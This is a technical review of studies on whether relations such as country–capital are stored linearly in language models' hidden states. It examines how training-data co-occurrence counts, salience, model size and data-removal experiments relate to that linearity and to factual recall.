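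The count is also an average over a whole relation. The workshop version includes the words "on average", but the main abstract omits them, so it reads as though each subject and object had to appear together a thousand or more times. A pair's own count can be far from the average, because a few famous pairs may account for most of a relation's co-occurrences. For example, if one pair appears together 20,000 times and nine others appear together 10 times each, the average is 2,009, which is just above the threshold for OLMo-7B even though nine of the ten facts are rare.

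The thresholds don't indicate which of those ten facts the LRE would handle well. This limits Merullo and colleagues' proposal to manipulate training data to meet specific thresholds. A developer who added two thousand mentions of a single pair would raise the relation's average, but the model might still need to see many different pairs to learn a map that works for all of them.

### Is anything linear below the threshold?

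A high average above the threshold is compatible with almost any result below it. Merullo and colleagues write in their abstract that linear representations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold, which allows for linear relations below it. Their conclusion makes the much stronger claim that "frequencies below a certain threshold for a given model will not yield LREs".

The evidence supports the version in the abstract. Stars and their constellations appear together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data, roughly 1 percent of the model's threshold. The relation's causality is 0.44, which is well short of 0.9. But with dozens of constellations to choose from, edits would rarely succeed that often by chance, so the LRE must capture part of what the model does. "Will not yield" is therefore inaccurate for this relation.

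The correlation of 0.82 is consistent with either a gradual rise in linearity or a jump. If causality were 0 below some count and 1 above it, with relations spread evenly on both sides, the Pearson correlation would be about 0.87, and a noisy gradual rise could produce a similar figure. A gradual rise seems more likely, at least for relations as a whole, because so many relations have intermediate scores, including constellations in OLMo-7B and, in Hernandez and colleagues' results for GPT-J, company headquarters and people's mothers. Individual facts could still switch abruptly, since a causality of 44 percent could mean that the map works perfectly for some stars and not at all for others.

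Low scores below the threshold also have more than one possible explanation. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that linear representations of common concepts may just be easier to identify with current methods, rather than more prevalent. Ambiguous names could cause this, since the obscure actors and stars that a model confuses with something better known are also rare in the training text. An LRE would then do badly on them even if the model stored the relation linearly for every subject it recognised.

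A co-occurrence count of 50,000 is therefore a good reason to expect a relation to be linear in OLMo-7B. A count of 200 makes linearity less likely, but the only way to find out is to fit the LRE.

### The count and the stage of training

Linear structure might come from a model being well trained rather than from frequent co-occurrence. To separate these effects, Merullo and colleagues used the OLMo checkpoints to compare relations that reach a given co-occurrence count early in training with relations that reach it late.

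Between the first checkpoint and the last, the number of training tokens grows about fiftyfold, and if the corpus is well mixed, so does each relation's co-occurrence count. Suppose one relation has a count of 2,000 at the first checkpoint, when training is 2 percent complete, and another starts at 40 and reaches 2,000 only at the last. If linearity depends on the count, the two relations should be about equally linear at those points, but if training itself produces linear structure, the second should be clearly more linear.

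Merullo and colleagues plotted causality against the number of co-occurrences so far and found that relations above the threshold had very high causality at every checkpoint, including the one at 41 billion tokens. *Linear structure of relations forms in LMs' hidden representations* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a poster on the same work, states that a common enough relation is linear regardless of the pretraining step. In the workshop version, they attributed linear representations to repeated occurrences and explicitly ruled out lengthy pretraining as the reason.

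A relation can also become linear late. Their charts for OLMo-7B appear to list the relations in order of causality at each checkpoint. The relation between a Pokémon and the one it evolves into ranks last of the 24 at 41 and 104 billion tokens, 19th at 209 billion, and 11th at both 419 billion and the end of training. The top of the list changes less. A country's largest city, language and capital are the first three relations at 41 billion tokens, and all are still in the top five at 2 trillion.

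The result fits a threshold in the total number of co-occurrences better than one in their rate, although Merullo and colleagues write in their discussion of terms that appear "at a consistent enough rate". A total of 2,000 co-occurrences is almost 50 per billion tokens after 41 billion tokens, but only 1 per billion after 2 trillion. If a relation needed a fixed rate to become linear, the required count would rise steadily during training, and a single count threshold would not fit all eight checkpoints. The accumulated count can also explain why the Pokémon relation moved up the list, but the rate can't, because in a well-mixed corpus it stays about the same throughout training.

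The evidence is limited to scatter plots and a description of them, with no statistical model that estimates the effects of count and training stage together. The relations that reach the threshold early also differ in kind from those that reach it late. The early ones are probably mostly about countries, and they may be easy to represent linearly for reasons unrelated to frequency. If so, their high scores at 41 billion tokens would make the stage of training look less important than it is. The results show that relations can be linear after those 41 billion tokens, or 2 percent of training, but that is already a lot of text, and what happens earlier is unknown.

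Merullo and colleagues also stop short of claiming that co-occurrence causes linearity, because they could not afford to retrain models on altered data.

### Three models and the effect of size

OLMo-1B needs 2.2 times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B. Larger models may need less exposure to form a linear representation, which would fit the common finding that larger models learn more from the same text. In their introduction, Merullo and colleagues list as a finding that linear representations are related to model size as well as frequency. In the results section, they say more cautiously that scale may affect the threshold, but that they can't draw conclusions from only three models.

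The cautious version is better because only one pair of models comes from the same family, and even these two are from different releases, in April and July 2024. The 2.2-fold difference between them is also not large for this method. If 24 relations were spread evenly on a log scale between 20 and several hundred thousand co-occurrences, each would have about 1.5 times the count of the one before it. A factor of 2.2 is less than two such steps, so one or two relations with unusual scores could account for it. The intermediate checkpoints add points to the plots, but these come from the same relations.

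Model size alone doesn't explain GPT-J's threshold, which is only about half of OLMo-7B's even though GPT-J has slightly fewer parameters. The different counting method doesn't explain the gap either, because whole-document counts tend to be too high. Counting by sequence would probably lower GPT-J's threshold further, to around 700 if the relationship found in OLMo also holds for the Pile.

The training data is a more plausible explanation. The Pile draws on 22 sources, and a co-occurrence there may be more likely to state the fact than one on an average web page in Dolma. The amount of training also differs. GPT-J reached its threshold within 402 billion tokens, so 1,097 co-occurrences correspond to 2.7 per billion tokens, compared with about 1 per billion for the finished OLMo-7B. If a model partly forgets a pair between appearances, closely spaced appearances might have more effect. But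 that would be hard to reconcile with the finding that a single threshold works across OLMo's checkpoints, and three models are too few to decide between these explanations.

The one-billion-parameter OLMo model seems to need about twice as many co-occurrences as the more capable seven-billion-parameter model. If this difference is real, it qualifies the claim in Merullo and colleagues' abstract that the link between frequency and linearity holds in all phases of pretraining and is therefore unaffected by the model's underlying capability. The checkpoints support this claim only for a single model as it improves.

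### Knowing a fact without storing it linearly

Frequent facts are also the ones models recall best, as Merullo and colleagues note from earlier research. Linearity might then be just another sign that the model knows a relation well. To test this, they compared causality with recall, measuring recall by giving the model five worked examples and then asking for the object.

Causality and recall are closely related. In OLMo-7B, causality had a correlation of 0.74 with recall, compared with 0.82 with co-occurrence. In the finished model, a relation's causality and recall scores differ by 11 percent on average. Merullo and colleagues connect this to the idea that a model uses the examples in its prompt to find a linear map from inputs to outputs. If so, relations with good recall would also tend to have a good LRE.

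The relation between stars and their constellations is the clearest exception. OLMo-7B names the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, but the relation's causality is only 44 percent. The only other relation in which recall is far higher than causality is between products and the companies that make them, and it is also infrequent. Merullo and colleagues consider how models recall these facts an open question.

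The model may have worked out many of the stars' constellations from their names. Rohweder and colleagues mention a star in the dataset called rho01 Cnc, and Cnc is the standard abbreviation for Cancer. A model that has learned the abbreviations can name the constellation without ever having read about the star. This would explain how it gets 84 percent right after so few co-occurrences, and it would make the relation a poor example of a fact memorised in a non-linear form. Something similar could be true of the second exception, since product names often include the manufacturer's name, but that is a guess.

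Causality can also exceed recall. At one point in training, the relation between countries and their typical foods had 65 percent causality but only 42 percent recall. Merullo and colleagues found that such gaps close as training continues, and they interpret this as linear structure forming before the model can reliably give the answer. This interpretation is appealing because the model might first organise countries and foods in matching ways and only later get the details right.

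The gap could also have less interesting explanations. A country has many typical dishes, so a model can give a reasonable answer and still be marked wrong. Causality doesn't depend on the correct answer in the same way, because an edit can switch the model from one food to another even if its original answer was wrong. The ordinary causality score also seems fairly lenient, and the gap might be smaller or absent on the stricter version.

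Recall and causality appear to be almost unrelated across individual facts, with correlations of −0.03 in OLMo-7B and −0.12 in GPT-J. Merullo and colleagues report these correlations for the measures they later use to estimate word frequencies, and they seem to have taken the measures fact by fact. So although relations that a model recalls well tend to be linear, the edit apparently doesn't work best on the particular facts that the model gets right.

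The two results are compatible. The correlation of 0.74 weights every relation equally, while the largest relations, such as those with hundreds of people or companies, dominate the fact-by-fact figures. A relation's LRE is also a single map for all its subjects, so it may reflect how the model represents the relation in general more than the information it stores about any one subject. This would fit the earlier finding that LREs work about equally well when fitted on examples the model gets wrong.

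### Commonsense relations

In an appendix, Merullo and colleagues repeated the analysis for OLMo-7B on eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin and the tool for a given task. Frequency and causality correlated at 0.42, about half the correlation for factual relations.

They suspect the counts are the problem. The dataset links "researching history" to "historian", but a text can explain what historians do in many ways without using that exact phrase, so a search for the two terms misses most of them. Counts work better for pairs like "coconut" and "brown". For similar reasons, they left out the relations about social bias. A model may associate pilots with men, but it does not learn this mainly from seeing "pilot" and "man" together, the way it might learn the link between France and Paris.

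That explanation is reasonable, but eight relations are too few to show that frequency matters less for commonsense relations than for factual ones. With eight independent data points, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.42 runs from about −0.40 to 0.87, so frequency could matter just as much for commonsense relations, or it could have no effect on them at all.

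## Does the link with frequency hold in later models?

Merullo and colleagues found their correlation of 0.82 between co-occurrence and causality in the April 2024 version of OLMo-7B. In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues published a similar comparison for OLMo 3 7B, a later model whose training data is also public. They found a weaker link in the same direction and a better predictor of linearity than frequency.

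### Frequency counts for OLMo 3

Rohweder and colleagues used 28 relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset and counted documents in the three training mixes that OLMo 3's developers published. For each fact, they recorded how many documents contain the subject, the object and both. They then compared these counts with the faithfulness of each relation's LRE:

| Frequency measure | Spearman correlation with faithfulness |
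|---|---|
| Documents with the object | 0.571 |
| Share of the subject's documents that also contain the object (pooled over the relation) | 0.550 |
| Documents with both subject and object | 0.457 |
| Documents with the subject | 0.138 |

With 28 relations, a correlation of 0.457 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.71. The link is probably real, but it could be anywhere from weak to strong. Rohweder and colleagues call these associations exploratory. Some relations share subjects or objects, so they aren't 28 independent data points. The full table also covers ten frequency measures, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

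The correlation for objects is almost the same as in the earlier study (0.59), while the one for subjects fell from 0.66 to 0.14. Object frequency now ranks above co-occurrence, but the gap is too small to be reliable with so few relations. Object frequency may also partly reflect the number of possible answers. Relations with few possible answers, such as continents or sports, tend to have very common words as answers, and having fewer answers makes high faithfulness easier to reach.

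Rohweder and colleagues do not report the counts for each relation or look for a threshold, so their results don't show whether relations in OLMo 3 still become reliably linear at around two thousand co-occurrences.

### Why the link might look weaker

The new study differs from the old one in several ways, and the choice of score may matter most. Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness, while Merullo and colleagues report their correlations for causality. The two scores can differ sharply for a single relation. For countries and their currencies, Hernandez and colleagues found a causality of 0.98 in GPT-J but a faithfulness of 0.58. In OLMo 3, the faithfulness is 0.40. Countries and currencies presumably appear together often, so this relation would fit the trend under causality but not faithfulness.

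Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a third measure of linearity in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. They fitted a linear map for each relation and measured how much closer in direction it brought the subject's vector to the object's. Across 28 relations and four models, this measure correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90. But in their examples, the relation between stars and constellations scores almost the same as the one between landmarks and countries (0.92 and 0.94), although the LREs for OLMo 3 have a faithfulness of 0.47 on the first and 0.80 on the second. This may be because the vectors for constellations resemble one another, so a map can land near all of them without picking the right one. Since constellations are the best-known example of a rare and non-linear relation, the choice of measure could noticeably affect any correlation with frequency.

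The set of relations also changed. Rohweder and colleagues included four that Merullo and colleagues had left out: three linking first names to their typical birthplace, religion and gender, and one linking landmarks to continents. The maps for birthplace and religion have a faithfulness of 0.97. A model can learn to associate a name with a religion from many indirect clues, so the number of documents containing both words may not reflect how much relevant text it has read. Faithfulness is 0.92 for landmarks and continents, although many of the landmarks are obscure. Relations like these would weaken the overall correlation with co-occurrence even if it were as strong as before for the original 24.

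Using ranks could also lower the correlation, because it gives a step in faithfulness from 0.88 to 0.89 the same weight as a step from 0.07 to 0.30. Eleven of the 28 relations have a faithfulness of 0.86 or more, and their order is partly noise, since a single country shifts the score for capitals by 4 percentage points.

The counting method is a less likely explanation. Rohweder and colleagues searched whole documents for the literal names and ignored aliases, so "USA" would not count as a mention of the United States. But Merullo and colleagues don't mention aliases either, and their counts by document closely matched their counts by training sequence.

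Adding aliases might not help. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled the entities mentioned throughout English Wikipedia, including mentions by pronoun, and used the labels to check simple text searches. Adding aliases made the searches worse, because an alias such as "Buffalo" also matches a football team and an animal. When they took many results per entity, only 27 percent of the passages from one search with aliases were about the right entity, compared with 84 percent for a search on the main name alone. They also trained small models on this text. In the largest, the number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted recall better than the count for either one. This supports the emphasis on co-occurrence for recall, but not for linearity.

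The weaker link is also unlikely to come from Rohweder and colleagues tuning the LREs on the subjects they scored. Their scores include even the subjects they used as worked examples and to fit the map. For capitals, these make up 16 of the 24 countries. This probably inflates the scores of small relations most. Several of those relations are about countries, which are common in text, so the inflation would tend to make the link with frequency look stronger.

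The changes in score and relations seem the most plausible reasons for the weaker link, but a direct test would need causality scores for OLMo 3 on the original 24 relations.

### A predictor that ignores the relation

The main result of the October 2026 paper concerns what the authors call an entity lens. It adapts the Jacobian lens of Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which averages Jacobians over many varied prompts to find what a hidden state disposes the model to say. Rohweder and colleagues instead use one neutral prompt, "{} is known for", and compute the Jacobians *J*ᵢ at reference entities of the same type as the subject, such as other countries. There are two versions:

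- The **contrastive lens** takes the mean of *J*ᵢ(**s** − **s**ᵢ), which removes what the subject shares with the reference entities. For Russia, it should favour "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe".
- The **non-contrastive lens** takes the mean of *J*ᵢ**s** and keeps the shared associations.

Either version ranks every token in the vocabulary. Rohweder and colleagues then ask the model a question, such as what the capital of France is, and look up the rank of its answer in the lens's list. They base a relation's score on the median rank over its subjects. In OLMo 3, the median rank is about 7 for capitals and about 30,000 for chief executives.

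The lens receives no information about the relation or its objects. Even so, the contrastive score has a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness across the 28 relations. It stays between 0.70 and 0.80 when Rohweder and colleagues leave out any one type of subject, such as people. They repeated the test in six other models and compared the lens with a simpler tool, the logit lens, which feeds the subject's hidden state straight into the model's output layer:

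| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Non-contrastive entity lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The correlation is positive in all seven models, but highest in the model used for the main analysis. It also depends on the prompt. In Qwen3 8B, the original wording gave only 0.34, and other wordings gave between 0.24 and 0.73. The 0.66 in the table comes from putting a line break before the prompt to correct for unusually large hidden states at the first position. The results for three other models also use this change.

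Results from the lens and the LRE should also correlate somewhat, because both methods apply averaged Jacobians to the subject's hidden state. If the Jacobians vary little between subjects, both should work well. The logit lens uses no Jacobians but still predicts well in Qwen3 8B and Mistral, which suggests that the shared method isn't the whole explanation. However, it predicts little in OLMo 3.

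Rohweder and colleagues interpret the result in terms of salience, meaning that a relation is linear to the extent that a subject readily evokes the answer before the model is given the question. To check this, they had the model write freely about each subject and recorded how often it mentioned the correct object. It mentioned the country for 96 percent of cities, but the father for only 11 percent of people. Across 14 relations, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens placed the object in its top five.

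Salience predicts linearity much less well for individual facts. Within each relation, Rohweder and colleagues compared the answer's rank in the lens with its rank in the LRE's output, and found correlations from −0.40 to 0.66, with a median of 0.24. They attribute the low values to ambiguous names and uninformative first tokens, which is plausible for the worst relations. But the weak result leaves open whether salience explains linearity for individual facts, or whether relations with salient answers tend to be linear for some other reason.

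### Relations with very few or very many answers

Object cardinality, the average number of subjects that share an object, ranges from 1 to 189 across the 28 relations. On its own, it correlates only weakly with faithfulness (0.36), but it helps explain which relations depart from the lens's prediction.

Faithfulness is 29 percentage points above the prediction for first names and their gender, and 24 points above for landmarks and continents. A map that only has to choose between two answers can be right even when the answer is not what the subject is known for, as with the gender of a woman called Mary. Faithfulness is also 26 points above the prediction for universities, although the dataset has 69 different ones for 91 people. The model's first token for this relation is so often "University" that the map has fewer real choices than the cardinality suggests.

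The largest shortfalls are for fathers (38 points), mothers (30) and chief executives (26). In these relations, almost every subject has its own object and there are hundreds of possible answers. Each capital also belongs to a single country, yet capitals reach a faithfulness of 0.88, so having a separate object for each subject can't by itself explain the shortfalls. But the capital relation has only 24 answers and its subjects are far better known, so rare co-occurrence could explain part of the shortfall for parents and chief executives.

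Cardinality does not explain the correlation between lens score and faithfulness, which rose slightly, to 0.76, when Rohweder and colleagues controlled for cardinality. The correlation was 0.78 when they also controlled for how likely the model is to produce each answer token after a generic opening. They did not control for co-occurrence in the training data.

### Swapping the parts of a map

If linearity depends mainly on what the subject evokes, an LRE should work almost as well when its subject term, β*W***s**, comes from elsewhere. Besides swapping terms between capitals and largest cities for 22 countries, Rohweder and colleagues did the same with sports and playing positions for 24 athletes, and also tried the entity lens as a substitute. They kept each relation's offset and counted the correct answers:

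| Relation | Original subject term | Term from the paired relation | Non-contrastive entity lens | Offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22 countries) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22 countries) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Playing position (24 athletes) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (24 athletes) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The subject term from the paired relation works nearly as well as the original in three of the four cases. This fits the results of Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025). In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, they applied the map for each of 47 relations to the subjects of all the others, and some maps scored above 0.7 on related relations. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country something belongs to, more than they encode separate relations.

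The entity lens tests salience more directly, with mixed results. It does almost as well as the original term for athletes, but recovers only 7 capitals and 4 largest cities, while the original term recovers 12 of each. A term from a prompt about the country's currency does about as well as the lens, recovering 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. Naming the relation in the prompt therefore seems to bring out information about cities that "is known for" does not. The lens is also unstable. Its score for playing positions varied from 7 to 20 out of 24 when Rohweder and colleagues recomputed the offset from 500 random sets of reference athletes.

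These relations were not a random sample, since the test requires working LREs. The father and mother relations would have been a harder test, because both answers are people's names, but their LREs almost never give the right answer.

### Capitals of rarer countries

The same experiment provides some evidence on frequency within a single relation. Nine of the 22 countries come from the original dataset, and Rohweder and colleagues added the other 13, which they describe as rarer in text. The model correctly names the capital and largest city of all 22. The LRE recovers the capitals of 7 of the 9 original countries but only 5 of the 13 added ones, and the numbers for largest cities are identical.

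We would expect this result if linear structure weakens for rarer subjects. It also rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the model doesn't know the rarer capitals. But with so few countries, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The results for largest cities add little independent support because they come from the same countries.

The errors suggest that frequency isn't the only factor. For Ivory Coast and Morocco the LRE gives Paris, and for Switzerland it gives Geneva, although Switzerland and Bern must appear together in a great many documents. The model may associate Switzerland more strongly with Geneva than with Bern, which a count of documents containing Switzerland and Bern would not show.

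### Linear facts as a basis for learning new ones

A second paper from October 2026, Mehri and Schütze's *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, covers more models and relations. They studied 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to see whether linear facts are more useful to a model when it learns something new.

For each relation, they replaced each answer with a random label, usually an animal. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", the new fact for Paris is "crab". They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the new facts for some of the places, without revealing the rule, and tested it on the rest. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can only get Munich right by using what it learned about the two cities before fine-tuning.

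Before the fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured linearity with a probe. They compressed each subject's hidden state to 16 numbers, trained a linear classifier to predict the original answer, and scored it on subjects it had not seen. After fine-tuning, every model generalised better on the relations with higher probe scores, with Pearson correlations from 0.87 to 0.92.

The model's recall of the original relation was a weaker predictor, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.74. The probe also helped predict the errors. Its top three answers included 21.5 percent of the fine-tuned models' mistakes, compared with 8.8 percent when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the mistakes between subjects. So linearity appears to capture something important about how these models learn, beyond whether they know the fact.

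Mehri and Schütze's paper is less informative about frequency than its controls might suggest. They counted how often each subject appears in version 1.7 of Dolma, averaged the logarithm of the counts over each relation, and used these averages for all 11 models, whatever their training data. Controlling for frequency in this way lowered the correlation between linearity and generalisation by only 0.01 to 0.02. The correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.82 when they also controlled for recall and for the numbers of subjects and answers.

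This does not mean that linearity is unrelated to frequency. Mehri and Schütze don't report the correlation between the two, but the size of the drop gives a rough idea of what it could be. The partial correlation between *x* and *y*, controlling for *z*, is:

(*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √[(1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)]

Suppose linearity and generalisation have a correlation of 0.90, and subject frequency has a correlation of 0.4 with each. Controlling for subject frequency then gives a partial correlation of (0.90 − 0.16) / 0.84 = 0.88, a drop of about the size they found. Their results are therefore compatible with a moderate link between subject frequency and linearity.

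They also counted only subjects, and of the three basic counts, subject frequency had the weakest link with faithfulness in OLMo 3. Their method would be hard to apply to some of the relations most relevant to the thresholds, because it requires at least five subjects per answer, which rules out capitals, for example.

### Does salience compete with frequency?

Salience could be an alternative to frequency as an explanation for linearity, or it could be how frequency has its effect. The second seems more natural, since a model presumably learns to associate Paris with France because so many texts mention both.

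Faithfulness might be linked to the share of documents mentioning the subject that also mention the object, rather than to the raw number that mention both. An obscure landmark may appear in only a few documents, nearly all of which name its country. A country and its currency may appear together in millions of documents, but these are a small share of the documents that mention the country. In OLMo 3, landmarks and countries have a faithfulness of 0.80, twice that of countries and currencies. Across all 28 relations, this share has a slightly higher correlation with faithfulness than the raw count does (0.55 compared with 0.46), but the difference is well within the margin of error. Averaging the share over individual facts does no better than the count (0.45).

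A share can't be the whole explanation either, because in a well-mixed corpus it stays about the same throughout training. Merullo and colleagues found that relations were reliably linear once their average count passed a threshold, regardless of when in training that happened, so the model also seems to need enough examples in total. Perhaps a fact has to appear often enough for the model to learn it, and prominently enough to stand out from everything else the model associates with the subject.

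The data to test this already exist. If co-occurrence affected linearity only through salience, its correlation with faithfulness (0.46) would be roughly the product of its correlation with the lens score and the lens score's correlation with faithfulness (0.74). The correlation between co-occurrence and the lens score would then be about 0.62. A much lower figure would suggest that frequency also affects linearity in some other way. Rohweder and colleagues don't report this correlation, but their released code computes both the counts and the lens scores.

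## Does co-occurrence cause linear representations?

Nobody has yet shown that co-occurrence causes linear representations. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, since they did not retrain OLMo on altered text. Other researchers have retrained models after changing how often names appear together and found that this affects which facts a model learns, but they did not check whether it also affects linearity.

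### What else could explain the correlation?

Linear representations can't cause co-occurrence, because a model's representations don't affect the text it learned from. But some other property of a relation could make it both common in text and easy to represent linearly.

Fame is the most obvious alternative cause. Many documents mention France, and the model learns much more from them than the name of its capital. The hidden state for France may become so detailed that a linear map can read almost any fact from it. France and Paris also appear together often because both are famous. If fame is the cause, adding documents that mention an obscure star with its constellation would increase linearity no more than adding other documents about the star.

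The agreement between OLMo and GPT-J does not rule out fame as an alternative explanation, even though the models learned from different text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in each of five corpora mention both the subject and the answer of each question in a trivia dataset. The counts had Spearman correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between corpora. Pairs that are common in one corpus tend to be common in the others, so comparing corpora can't separate co-occurrence from fame.

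The number of possible answers could also produce the correlation. Relations with few possible answers tend to score higher, and some of them, such as capitals, are also common in text. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the number of possible answers correlated only weakly with faithfulness in OLMo 3.

The type of relation matters as well. Several of the most linear relations are about countries. A country's language, capital and largest city are all related to its location, so a model that arranges countries by region might make all three relations linear, whatever their co-occurrence counts. A mother's name has no such connection to the other facts a model learns about a person.

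Finally, pairs that appear together more often probably also appear in more varied wording, and experiments suggest that this variety affects linearity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. When the biographies did not vary in wording or order, the models could memorise the text, but a linear probe could not read a person's attributes from the hidden state of the name. The probe succeeded when the training text included reworded or reordered versions. At least in this artificial setting, a high co-occurrence count is therefore not enough by itself to produce a linear representation.

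Merullo and colleagues speculate that how facts are presented has minimal impact, citing *T-REx* and the strength of their own correlation. Neither is strong evidence. *T-REx* concerns whether a passage that names both the subject and the object states the fact, not how many different ways writers state it. And if pairs that co-occur more often are also described in more varied ways, the correlation would be strong whether frequency or variety was responsible.

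A regression that includes all of these properties would help. Mehri and Schütze used similar controls, but they had 70 relations. Merullo and colleagues had 24, which is very few for separating four or five properties that tend to rise and fall together.

### Removing a third of the corpus

Changing the training text avoids most of these problems because researchers can compare the same fact at two frequencies. Kandpal and colleagues did this for recall. They had found that the language model BLOOM-176B answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and over 55 percent when ten thousand did. To test whether the documents were the cause, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of English web pages. They chose 100 questions from each tenfold range of document counts, deleted every document that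 mentioned both the subject and the answer of any chosen question, and trained a second model on what was left.

Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents and barely changed on questions with few, which the first model mostly got wrong anyway. However, the deletions removed about 30 percent of the corpus, and the second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at the affected questions, but a weaker model would do worse on those too. Still, a slight general decline can't easily explain the large drop on common facts.

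They also checked two of the alternative explanations. Human annotators given the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the rare questions, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, accuracy no longer correlated with how common either name was, which suggests that fame without co-occurrence does little for recall. Fame may do more for linearity, which depends on how the model represents the subject in general.

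### Retraining short stretches of OLMo 2

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made much smaller changes to the training data. They used OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters and facts from 12 relations, such as the country where a place is located or the company that makes a product. The models had to rank the correct answer above the other candidates. Two of the researchers, Elazar and Smith, also worked on the linearity study.

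For each fact, Nadkarni and colleagues found the first checkpoint from which the model always answered correctly. They then went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced some documents in the stretch of training between the two, and trained the model through that stretch again. Each stretch was 500 steps (roughly a billion tokens) for the smaller model and 150 steps for the larger one. More than 96 percent of the replacement documents had exactly as many tokens as the originals. They ran each version five times because repeated runs on identical data gave somewhat different results.

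They tried three changes, and compared accuracy on the affected facts with a baseline that always picks the relation's most common answer:

| Change | Documents replaced | Accuracy on the affected facts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that mention both subject and object | 0.5–4.7% | Falls, but stays 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline |
| Remove documents that mention either one | 17.3–43.7% | Falls far enough to suppress learning completely |
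| Bring forward documents that mention both from the next stretch | 1.3–9.9% | Rises well above the baseline, but not to 100% |

Accuracy on all other facts hardly changed, so the replacements did not simply make the model worse overall. Co-occurrence therefore seems to be a cause of recall, and adding more of it makes a model learn facts sooner.

It is less clear why the models kept so much of their accuracy after the co-occurrences were removed. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from earlier documents, or by connecting several documents that each link one of the names to something else. The first explanation is quite plausible because most of the co-occurrences remained. The smaller model had trained for 1,500 steps before the first altered stretch of 500, so about three quarters of the co-occurrences up to the end of that stretch were still in its training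 data. For the larger model, the share was about 95 percent.

The second row is the best evidence that documents with only one of the names also matter, as the fame explanation predicts. But this change is very broad. For example, removing every document that mentions Canada may make the model less likely to answer "Canada", whatever the question.

The matching was also imprecise. Nadkarni and colleagues ran similar tests on multiple-choice questions, using search methods to find relevant documents. GPT-5 classified between 10 and 61 percent of the sampled matches as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and method. Even so, replacing a keyword search's top-ranked documents lowered the smaller model's accuracy on one set of science questions from 90 to 48 percent.

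These results are all about recall, which can be high without linearity, as it is for stars and their constellations. The altered stretches of training also come too early and are too short to test the thresholds. The smaller model had been trained on only about 4 billion tokens by the end of the first stretch. To reach the earlier OLMo-1B's threshold of 4,447 co-occurrences by then, a relation's pairs would need to appear together about a thousand times per billion tokens. At that rate, they would co-occur more than two million times over two trillion tokens.

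### Making all countries equally common

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the frequencies of many names at once. In ordinary text, these frequencies are roughly Zipfian, meaning a few names are very common and most are rare. For example, China appears 441 million times in OLMo 2's training data, while Luxembourg appears 6.8 million times.

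Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens and tested them on questions such as which of two countries is larger. Models this small don't learn the task from ordinary text, so the training data also included sentences that give the answer in the same form as the test. At first the models tended to choose the country they had seen more often. Later they favoured whichever country came first or last, and some then learned to compare areas. When the researchers selected text and answer sentences in which all countries were about equally common, the initial preference for common countries nearly disappeared, and the models learned the correct comparison soonest.

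Chan and colleagues also varied the share of task sentences. The models learned the task when these sentences made up 0.1 or 1 percent of the data, but not at 0 or 0.01 percent. They call this a critical density. It shows that learning something can require a minimum amount of data, but it is only a distant analogue of a co-occurrence threshold. They tested only four levels, so the minimum could be anywhere from about 110,000 to 1.1 million tokens of task sentences. All the models trained on the same total amount of text, so the minimum could also be a number of sentences rather than a density. This experiment can't distinguish the two, though the OLMo checkpoints suggest that the total number is what matters for linearity.

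Chan and colleagues acknowledge a further problem, which is that changing frequencies in real text also changes its subject matter. To make Madagascar as common as the United States, they had to leave out a lot of text about American politics and include more about Madagascar. They know of no straightforward solution. Like Nadkarni and colleagues, they measured the models' answers rather than their internal representations.

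### What LMEnt adds

LMEnt, a labelled version of Wikipedia by Gottesman and colleagues, makes it much easier to plan changes to training data, although they did not make any themselves. The corpus has 3.6 billion tokens and comes with about 4,000 checkpoints from 12 models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters. For any checkpoint, researchers can look up which passages the model had already seen that mention both members of a pair.

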